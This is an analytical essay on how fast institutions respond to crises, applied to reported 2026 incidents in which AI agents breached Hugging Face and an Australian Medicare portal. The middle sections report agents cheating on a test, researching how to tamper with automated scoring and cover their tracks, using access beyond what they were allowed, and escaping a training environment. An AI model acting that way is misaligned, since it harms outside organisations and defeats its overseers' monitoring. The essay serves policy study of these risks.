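None of these comparisons is an experiment. People usually write about South Korea and Taiwan because they did well, and a search for countries that learned from a crisis will turn up successes. Including Canada and Britain's autumn response makes the pattern much weaker.

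The results also depend on which event the response is timed from. The American response to Silicon Valley Bank took three days from the run or 16 months from the warnings. Several factors usually changed together. Taiwan had a command centre, scanners, trained staff and a public that remembered SARS, and nobody can tell from one country how much each contributed. Memories of past crises were not always recent; Taiwan's was nearly 17 years old.

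Comparisons within one crisis are more convincing because more of the circumstances are the same. The Fed reopened an old programme in three days but needed over three months to open a new one. The bank regulators guaranteed deposits in a weekend but could not finish a supervisory agreement in seven months. Both comparisons suggest that institutions act fastest when the measure already exists, the law already allows it and everyone can see the harm. Britain met those conditions by October 2020 and still acted late, so they are not enough to ensure a fast response.

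It is harder to say whether they are necessary. All the faster responses were to crises similar enough to earlier ones that people could reuse a test procedure, a lending programme or an evacuation law. These responses are poor evidence of how quickly the same institutions would respond to something unfamiliar. The first-time delays in the table at the start are a better guide.

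## How fast AI failures move and how quickly they have been handled

Well before AI agents existed, automated systems caused harm faster than people could respond. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in a little over half an hour. Computer programs did much of the trading. According to the regulators' joint report, a widely traded contract on the S&P 500 share index lost more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. The exchange's software then automatically halted trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price steadied and began to rise. The regulators approved new trading halts for individual shares 35 days after the crash and took 147 days to publish their explanation of it.

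Knight Capital, a large American broker, had just installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers when, on 1 August 2012, an old program on the eighth began sending orders by mistake. In 45 minutes it sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212, and the firm lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse.

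In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, according to Chatham House. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering an internet address that the program checked, without knowing beforehand that this would work. Meanwhile, some British hospital trusts had shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. Two months before the attack, Microsoft had issued a fix for the weakness that WannaCry used, so installing the fix promptly would have protected these hospitals better than any emergency response.

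### The AI incidents of 2026, by lag

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly during tests or training. The table covers the four best-documented responses. The dates for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, come from the company, except in the last row, where they come from a lawsuit against it.

| Response | Detection lag | Reporting lag | Decision and implementation lags | Response latency |
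|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face ends an intrusion, July | About half a day | None | 2 days | 2½ days |
| OpenAI stops the test behind that intrusion, July | 8 days | 1 day | Same day | 9 days |
| Australia takes a Medicare portal offline, September | 54 days | 29 days | 5½ days | 88½ days |
| OpenAI stops a training run, 20 September (alleged) | Minutes | Included in the next column | 2 hours | About 2 hours |

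The first two rows describe the same attack. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, could end the intrusion into its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible.

### Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability, apparently to cheat on the test. The research organisation METR later estimated that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, an average of two or three a minute.

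Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack and said it had gone to law enforcement, but it still did not know who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

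According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems on 19 July. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. On 20 July the two companies compared findings and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI began containment that day and told the public on 21 July.

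OpenAI (2026) announced that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true, but it makes the company's detection look better than it was. The alert of 19 July concerned a separate episode, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure six days after the Hugging Face attack had ended. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice.

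There were also earlier signs. OpenAI says an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was exchanging messages with others and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were misusing an internal system, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of that system. The responders took the system offline and added restrictions. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again the next day.

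If the count starts on 26 May, OpenAI took 55 days to stop the tests, about six times the nine days in the table. Somebody noticed the early signs quickly, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. As at Chernobyl, the people who could act on the problem lacked information that the people who noticed it had, although here both groups worked for the same company. The delay may have made the attack more likely. OpenAI trained the main model behind it while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet, so the model may have learned to look for those opportunities.

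OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The on-call staff's decision to let the test continue is understandable, because agents often cheat on tests and a rule ending a test after any unexpected behaviour would stop many of them. But on 27 June the agents were already misusing a system outside the test. A narrower rule, ending a test only when that happens, would have stopped the run two weeks before the attack.

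OpenAI's measures became broader after 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved, though on 29 July it found one more version still running. It ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 18 August, 38 days after the attack began, it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported.

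METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published the first outside analysis, a 91-page report, on 26 August, after 46 days. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the missed signs in May and June therefore still comes mainly from the company itself. Exame notes that even for that week, the records were incomplete and so large that the researchers used AI agents to help read them.

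### The Medicare portal

At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records, and the government called the impact relatively minor.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline of what happened next, based on documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the access in Australian time. News reports often date the access to 18 June, which makes the gap 84 days.

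The size of the review helps explain the first 54 days, but not the next 29, when OpenAI already had the incident on record. In the middle of those 29 days, on 26 August, the company published its long report on Hugging Face.

The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Staff started checking the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. The agency took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day.

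The news then travelled slowly within the government. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute both heard on 19 September, nine days after the email, and the institute heard only after a ministerial adviser asked whether anyone had told it. The agency's security chief replied that staff had concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem first. Doing that first made sense for a minor breach, but the institute might have known whether other agencies should check their own systems.

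Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He is right, and the delay mattered because the same weakness remained open to anyone else for almost three months. An earlier email could not have prevented this intrusion, which was over long before OpenAI noticed it.

### Other developers, and a faster response

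Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest breach therefore became public three to four months after it happened.

Google's delay was similar. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a security test in May, according to a brief mention in bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report. Google confirmed the case in September, three to five months later. This evidence is thin and does not show when Google noticed or when it told the companies.

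On 8 October, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. An official said the department had processed none of them (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The government learned of the first application more than four months after it was submitted, and of the others after five to ten weeks.

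These delays cover only disclosed incidents, so they probably make disclosure look faster than it is. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says OpenAI had made only 27 such incidents public. If that is correct, at least 50 others were still undisclosed when the state sued.

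No court has tested these allegations, and the figure does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. California uses "loss of control" loosely, since OpenAI regained control by shutting things down.

The same complaint describes the fastest response in the table. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly got out of its restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. That is nearly three times as long as Knight Capital took to lose $460 million. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI had cut its detection time from eight days to minutes in about two months, and nearly all the remaining delay was in deciding and acting.

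### How long governments took

The next table counts from 21 July, when OpenAI told the public that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | News breaks of a Senate investigation of OpenAI | 51 |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | 70 |
| 30 September | News outlets report a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | 71 |
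| 9 October | A White House task force tells AI companies they must report incidents | 80 |
| Mid-October | The FTC demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | About 85 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 118 |

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate investigation reported by Solender and Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. A day later, ABC News described separate inquiries by lawmakers from both parties (*Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

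The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, acted sooner than its place in the table implies. *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* (Deutscher, 2026) covered the investigation on 30 September, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI's disclosure in July. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that in mid-October the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing material. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week.

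Most of these steps did not limit any harm, so they don't count as the end of the response latency. The accord of 29 September comes closer, because President Donald Trump and the companies agreed on internal controls and outside auditors. But the Associated Press reported that the arrangement was voluntary, so nobody can enforce it.

The instruction of 9 October is the first American step in the table that the government called compulsory. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, issued it one day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident prompted the instruction. The incident left 20 forms unprocessed, while a much more serious attack had been disclosed 80 days earlier without leading to a compulsory step in the table. The force did not exist in July, and a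 government body was among those affected this time, which probably explains much of the difference.

The order's force is doubtful. Aydogan notes that the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement. A week later the task force warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the 120-day clock started then, it runs out in mid-February 2027.

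California has also had trouble getting information. Its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in October (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). The state alleges that the company responded with public material and a few dozen redacted messages (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI told reporters that it had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Other companies' disclosures support the second point, but it doesn't address the complaint that investigators still lack a full list of incidents.

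Australia set up a task force the day the Medicare breach became news. It also plans to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian report based on Australia's ABC. Assistant minister Andrew Charlton complained that OpenAI's notice was late, incomplete and sent to the wrong place. The task force is examining whether the company broke any Australian law, though government sources thought that unlikely.

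The organisations that controlled the affected computers took nearly all the measures that limited harm in these cases. Hugging Face ended the intrusion, OpenAI shut down its models, and Services Australia took its portal offline. Regulators have mostly been finding out what happened. That was tolerable here because the intrusions were small and ended before any regulator knew about them.

### Ten doublings

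In the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions, the agents went after particular information, and the damage stayed limited rather than growing like an epidemic. None of the published accounts gives a doubling time for the harm. Any estimate of the harm from a failure that keeps growing therefore depends on an assumed growth rate.

Ten doublings multiply any quantity by 1,024. The table shows how long they take at three speeds. The last two columns apply the growth formula to two of the delays from 2026, the nine days before OpenAI stopped its tests and the 83 days before it told Australia.

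| Doubling time | Basis | Ten doublings take | Growth in 9 days | Growth in 83 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Assumed | 10 hours | Beyond any realistic limit | Beyond any realistic limit |
| 3 days | Measured for COVID-19 cases in Europe | 30 days | 8 times | About 200 million times, if nothing ran out |
| 4 months | Estimated for one measure of AI capability | 40 months | 5 per cent | 60 per cent |

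The one-hour figure is a guess, but WannaCry suggests it is not absurd. Growing from one infected computer to 200,000 takes between 17 and 18 doublings, or roughly one every 82 minutes on average over 24 hours. The true doubling time would be longer if the program started from several computers at once, as it may have. Early doublings would have been faster than the average, since the spread must have slowed towards the end of the day. At the average speed, ten doublings took less than 14 hours.

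If a harm doubled every hour, it would grow fourfold during even the alleged two-hour response of 20 September. The day OpenAI took to get from its alert to the connection with Hugging Face would allow 24 doublings, or growth of nearly 17 million times, though the supply of computers to infect or accounts to steal would run out long before that. A regulator that got involved after a week would be dealing with the aftermath. At this speed, the useful responses are those that can start without a meeting, like the five-second trading halt of 2010.

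The four-month figure refers to growth in the length of tasks AI models can complete. METR estimates this length at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need for the task. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimate that it has recently doubled about every four months. METR's own estimate in January 2026 was 89 days, which would shorten ten doublings from 40 months to 29.

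This measures capability, and nobody has shown that harm grows in proportion to it. A model that can work alone for twice as long may do no damage, or it may become able to do something it previously could not. METR also considers its measurements of the longest tasks unreliable, so the trend may already be hard to track.

Still, institutions have a realistic chance of keeping up with change at that pace. California sued 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure, which is about one doubling. A slow legislature can pass a law in three or four doublings, although the systems it first set out to regulate will be out of date by then. International rules would have more trouble keeping up. The 28 months from the discovery of the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol would be seven doublings, or 128-fold growth, and the amended health regulations took 69 months after the WHO first heard of COVID-19, or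 17 doublings.

Sudden incidents and capability growth need different kinds of monitoring, but they are connected. What agents can do in an afternoon depends on how capable they have become over the preceding months, so a safeguard that contained last year's models may fail against this year's. If capability doubles every four months and a company reviews its safeguards once a year, the models are eight times as capable at each review as at the one before. The scientific assessments under the Montreal Protocol come every four years. At the same growth rate, capability would double 12 times between assessments, growing about 4,000-fold.

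## How far the four crises are evidence about AI

The delays in past crises are evidence about AI only to the extent that an AI failure would resemble those crises. Researchers have disagreed about this since the spring of 2020, when they began asking whether governments would handle AI the way they were handling COVID-19.

### COVID-19 as a trial run

Many researchers hope that AI will transform the world gradually, in what they call a slow takeoff. By one common definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the usual rate.

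A gradual transition to advanced AI should let institutions learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a serious problem. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna argued that COVID-19 offered the same three opportunities and that most institutions wasted them.

Governments had experience of SARS but failed to apply it to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month of warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to buy protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, many people still dismissed COVID-19 as no worse than flu, so anyone who wanted early action seemed to be panicking. Krakovna expected the same with AI, because people can always say that the latest system is not real AI. She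 concluded that unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one, though she called the argument fairly speculative.

Her point about experience is too sweeping. Taiwan and South Korea had learned a lot from SARS and MERS, although Canada had not. A later comment under the post, apparently hers, is a little more hopeful. It says that Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid cancelling Christmas, but that governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. Small AI disasters might therefore give institutions useful practice, at least in responding to warnings that resemble earlier ones.

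In the discussion of the post, one researcher objected that COVID-19 had created new problems, such as worldwide shortages of supplies, while the underlying causes of AI failures would probably change little as systems became more powerful. If so, developers could study a failure in a weak system and prevent it in a strong one. He added that most governments had acted within about two months, which was too slow for the virus but fast enough for an AI transition lasting years. Others replied that governments had also failed at familiar tasks, and he accepted that this weakened his first point.

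The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that he was right about causes, but that this is less reassuring than it sounds. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) states that the agents had already found a way to cheat on their test and attacked mainly to learn how to tamper with the automated scoring so that it would not expose them. Developers have known for years that a system trained to raise a score may do so without doing the task, but they still did not prevent the attack.

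Another reader thought the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff more than a slow one. The virus appeared suddenly, whereas in a slow takeoff AI would already be doing much of the world's work, and its effects would be as obvious as cars in the street. Krakovna partly agreed. She thought the response in 2020 was most relevant to a transition lasting months, and the poor preparation before 2020 was most relevant to a slower one. But she doubted that visible effects would persuade everyone, because people with a harmless household robot might take it as proof that the warnings were exaggerated.

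Her distinction usefully separates two kinds of evidence. The 78 days Britain took to decide on a lockdown are some evidence about sudden failures. The years in which governments neglected to stock masks are more relevant to slow ones, and they are just as discouraging.

*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, an essay written when the pandemic was ending, recommends expecting the median outcome of past crises instead of the best or the worst. It predicts partial, improvised fixes and a lot of misinformation once AI affects politics. It also predicts that people will go on living with advanced AI even after it has killed millions, as they did with the virus. But the essay excludes takeovers that happen within hours, days or weeks, so it does not address the fastest failures.

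A reply to the essay rightly points out that the median outcome might be extinction. Everyone who studies past crises lives in a world that survived all of them, so the record cannot show how likely an unsurvivable crisis is.

### Chatham House's four factors

The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) is about which crises lead to lasting international rules, rather than how fast anyone limits the harm. It came out in March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face attack. It compares the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry attack and COVID-19, which the team chose partly because the responses were so different. Governments intervened from the centre in 2008, experts worked through informal networks against WannaCry, and most countries improvised in the pandemic.

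The team identifies four factors:

- Framing is whether people see an incident as an isolated failure or as a shared threat.
- Authority is whether someone whom others accept as legitimate can decide quickly.
- Existing pathways are the laws, forums and emergency procedures through which a decision can take effect.
- Incentives are whether the main players have reason to keep the new rules once the emergency is over.

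In the team's reading, the financial crisis had all of these, and it hurt every major economy at once. WannaCry led to reforms in Britain, where the new National Cyber Security Centre had technical credibility, but it changed little internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. During the pandemic, governments argued over the virus's origin and competed for vaccines, and the WHO could not enforce anything.

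These factors are plausible, but three cases are too few to test four factors. The financial crisis had all of them and COVID-19 had almost none, so any one of them, or something else, could explain the difference. The team also expects lasting rules when a crisis harms all the major powers. COVID-19 did that as thoroughly as any recent crisis, with more than 7 million recorded deaths and an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths. The team answers that governments blamed one another instead of recognising a shared danger. But then the factor depends on how governments react, which nobody can know until the crisis is under way.

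The weak rules in the United States after July 2026 fit the scheme, since the government's AI task force did not yet exist and the main developers were competing with one another. However, anyone who expected the government to regulate the industry lightly would have predicted the same outcome.

### If AI spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think ordinary institutions will usually have enough time to respond. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy. Researchers first invent a method, then companies build products with it, people learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws adjust. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go. Factories saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first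 central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis shows why caution is reasonable. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help predict an illness that nobody has noticed yet.

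If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI is more like the ozone hole than like Chernobyl, and governments can correct mistakes as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the trading halts introduced after the 2010 flash crash as an example of good regulation. But the new halts came weeks after prices had recovered, so they are a good example only for failures that people can recover from.

The evidence on how fast AI is spreading is disputed. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 40 per cent of American employees used AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023, and AI reached in two years a level of use that the internet took about five to reach. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in that comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users is misleading. In one survey, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but their use accounted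 for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It also reports an argument that past adoption rates may be a poor guide, because very capable systems could adapt to each organisation and learn on the job, removing the barriers that slowed earlier technologies.

Attackers may adopt AI quickly even if businesses adopt it slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), and their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They point out that defenders have long used software that finds security flaws far faster than any person can, although attackers could get the same tools.

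The incidents of 2026 also cast doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test. One could reply that a company has deployed an agent as soon as it gives the agent tools and a possible route to the internet. That definition is fair, but deployment in this sense can take an afternoon and doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise.

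Their original essay also imagines a robot that tries to steal paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly. They expected such behaviour to lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign". But on 27 June, OpenAI's staff found agents misusing an internal system and let the test continue. The essay also describes a program that learned to circle endlessly in a boat-racing game, collecting points instead of finishing the race, and predicts that agents designed this way will be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The agents of July 2026 were also trying to raise a score, but they were effective enough to break into another company.

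Still, the damage in these incidents was limited, and conventional security measures played a large part in that, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The more serious problem for their view is the quality of government. In slides for a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan said of preparations for catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track". In the 2026 essay, he and Kapoor admit that the United States is not good at the normal policymaking their approach depends on. Slow change helps only if someone uses the time, and the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had 16 months of warnings but did not prevent its failure.

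Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that regulation would be harder if people adopted AI for important tasks before regulators could intervene, and that their whole thesis would be more likely to be wrong if AI systems learned to improve themselves.

### The problem with famous cases

The ozone hole, Chernobyl, the financial crisis and COVID-19 are famous because they did great harm or threatened to. A slow response is one reason a crisis does great harm, so choosing famous cases makes institutions look slower than they usually are.

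Suppose that 100 outbreaks each double every three days, and that health services contain half of them after six days and half after 30. Outbreaks in the first group grow fourfold and those in the second about a thousandfold. A historian who studies the ten largest will miss every outbreak that was contained early, and will find an average delay of 30 days, although the average for all 100 is 18.

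Routine records, such as those Bochner and colleagues used to test the 7-1-7 target, partly make up for relying on famous cases. They suggest that ordinary responses are often faster than the famous ones but still tend to miss their targets.

Because of this bias, the four cases reveal little about how often institutions fail. They do show that capable governments can fail badly, and if an AI failure were irreversible, even a rare failure would matter. The cases may even be too mild to show how bad an irreversible failure would be, because people recovered from most of the harm in all four.

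Hindsight creates a different error, because after a disaster the warning that preceded it looks obvious and people forget the warnings that came to nothing. Suppose a disaster strikes in one year out of 100, nine out of ten disasters follow a warning, and similar warnings appear in a tenth of the quiet years. In 1,000 years there would be ten disasters, nine of them with a warning, and 99 false alarms. Someone who studied only the disasters would find a warning before nearly all of them, but an official who received a warning would have a one in 12 chance of facing a disaster.

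This partly excuses Farman, who spent a year doubting low ozone readings, and the OpenAI staff who saw agents misbehave, which is common, but it doesn't excuse governments that failed to buy masks. When the chance of harm is one in 12, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than a twelfth of the harm it would prevent, and masks are cheap compared with a pandemic. Krakovna's complaint about warning signs is strongest for cheap measures like masks and weaker for lockdowns.

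The measured response time also depends on the start date. A critic of the timing of Britain's first lockdown can count from the first reported case in Wuhan, which makes the delay about ten times as long as if a defender counts from the day British officials learned how far the virus had spread at home. The choice is even wider with AI, since a failure might start with the first break-in or with a mistake in training months earlier. Comparisons between AI incidents and past crises are therefore safer when they use the same kind of starting event, such as the first sign of trouble that someone noticed.

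### Where an AI failure would differ

Better case selection would still leave real differences between AI and the older crises. Some would probably make a response faster and others slower.

| Difference | Lag it affects most | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A developer can switch off its own model | Implementation | Shorter |
| The developer also holds most of the evidence | Reporting | Longer |
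| A system may hide its actions or copy itself | Detection and implementation | Longer |
| AI can help the people who respond | Detection | Shorter if its analysis is reliable |
| A developer that stops may lose ground to rivals | Decision | Longer |

**Switching off.** A company can shut down a model on its own computers within hours, whereas nobody could switch off the coronavirus, and CFCs stay in the air for decades after a ban. Being able to shut models down may have helped Hugging Face, which Kahn reports overcame the attack only because many of the agents stopped running. The outside investigators could not establish why the agents stopped, but thought OpenAI had probably ended their tests without realising what they were doing. No company can shut down every copy of an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its files. Narayanan and Kapoor think these models are only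 months behind the best closed ones.

The company that can stop a model also controls most of the information about what the model did. OpenAI did not preserve about 10 per cent of its agents' activity logs. According to Kahn, it gave the outside investigators six days in its offices and no access to the internal model that was largely responsible. The Soviet leadership also depended on the Chernobyl plant for its first reports, but Swedish scientists could detect the fallout in the air. Outsiders may have no comparable way to detect an AI failure inside a company. Wilkinson and colleagues write that regulators mostly lack the computing power to test advanced models themselves, so they rely on what developers report.

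**Hiding and copying.** A virus can spread unnoticed, but it does not adjust its behaviour to an investigation. Kahn reports that the agents extensively researched how to cover their tracks, so future investigators may have to treat some records as unreliable. If a system copied itself to outside computers, its developer could no longer switch it off. Kahn describes no such copying, so the July attack is not evidence that it can happen.

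AI sped up part of the response in July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring first revealed the attack and that the company's own AI agents then analysed the record of the attackers' actions. But Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the outside investigation, found that the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to follow. That is a bad sign for OpenAI's plan to have AI models monitor other models' written reasoning. Greenblatt also warned that agents may not always reason in ordinary language, which would make monitoring harder.

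**Rivals.** A developer that pauses puts itself at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on. American CFC producers faced a similar problem and accepted limits partly because a treaty would also bind foreign companies. Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason to worry about a race between countries, because they expect the harm from careless use of AI to fall mainly on the country that allows it. The Medicare breach, in which an American company's agent affected Australia, is a small counterexample.

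Some AI developers paused work in 2026 despite competition. Kahn reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped some training and its riskier tests, and called for a lawful way for developers to coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI paused some training too. So companies will sometimes stop for a while at their own expense, but these pauses are weak evidence that one would stop for a year while its rivals continued.

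## What would shorten the response to an AI failure

Adaptive planning works only if officials have enough time to use the warning. Let *T* be the time from the trigger to irreversible harm, and let *R*, *D* and *I* be the reporting, decision and implementation lags that remain after the trigger. The plan can succeed if

*R* + *D* + *I* < *T*

Detection lag is absent because someone has already noticed the trigger. If the measure is slow to work, planners have to add the effect lag to the left side.

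For a harm that keeps doubling, the time *T* from the trigger to the point of no return is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between them. Suppose planners set the trigger at about a thousandth of the irreversible level, which leaves ten doublings. The table compares *T* with three delays from earlier crises: about 36 hours to start evacuating Pripyat, 18 days from Lehman's failure to the rescue law, and 30 days from the WHO's first news of COVID-19 to its emergency declaration.

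| Doubling time | *T* | 36-hour response | 18-day response | 30-day response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 26 hours late | Over 17 days late | Over 29 days late |
| 12 hours | 5 days | In time | 13 days late | 25 days late |
| 2 days | 20 days | In time | In time by 2 days | 10 days late |
| 4 days | 40 days | In time | In time | In time |

Planners can also gain time by lowering the level of harm that triggers a response, but halving that level gains only the time the harm takes to double. If the harm doubles every hour, the response starts one hour earlier. Cutting a day from an approval procedure saves a day however fast the harm grows, so shortening delays matters most in the fastest failures.

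Prevention is the only option if *T* is shorter than the fastest response anyone could prepare, or if the irreversible step comes before the warning. One example is the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, point out that a government cannot "unrelease" weights once others have copies, so they would put most of the effort into preventing theft.

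They also describe a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until the developer loses control, over a few days to a few months. They want the US government to halt development, secure the weights and convene experts within 48 hours. That would be just about fast enough if the process took only a few days, whereas an 18-day response would work only if it took weeks. The scenario is an illustration, so these times are guesses.

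It may also be possible to lengthen *T*. Gruetzemacher suggests physical power-shutdown controls that only people can operate, and hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation before an autonomous system can act. He hopes such barriers would make some otherwise irreversible losses of control reversible, though still extremely costly.

### Reporting deadlines

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, under an amendment the governor signed in March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Both laws shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

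Developers can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice to show they are complying with the AI Act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Ortega proposes immediate notification, within 24 hours at most.

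| Rule | Deadline | Growth by then if harm doubles daily |
|---|---|---|
| Ortega's proposal | 24 hours | 2 times |
| EU code, critical infrastructure | 2 days | 4 times |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 8 times |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 32 times |
| SB 53 | 15 days | About 33,000 times |

It also matters when the reporting period starts. Under New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, so a company can't gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished.

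But many incidents would never trigger the reporting deadline. The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July attack on Hugging Face might fit the fourth kind, since the agents researched how to cover their tracks, but OpenAI could dispute that. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't fit any category.

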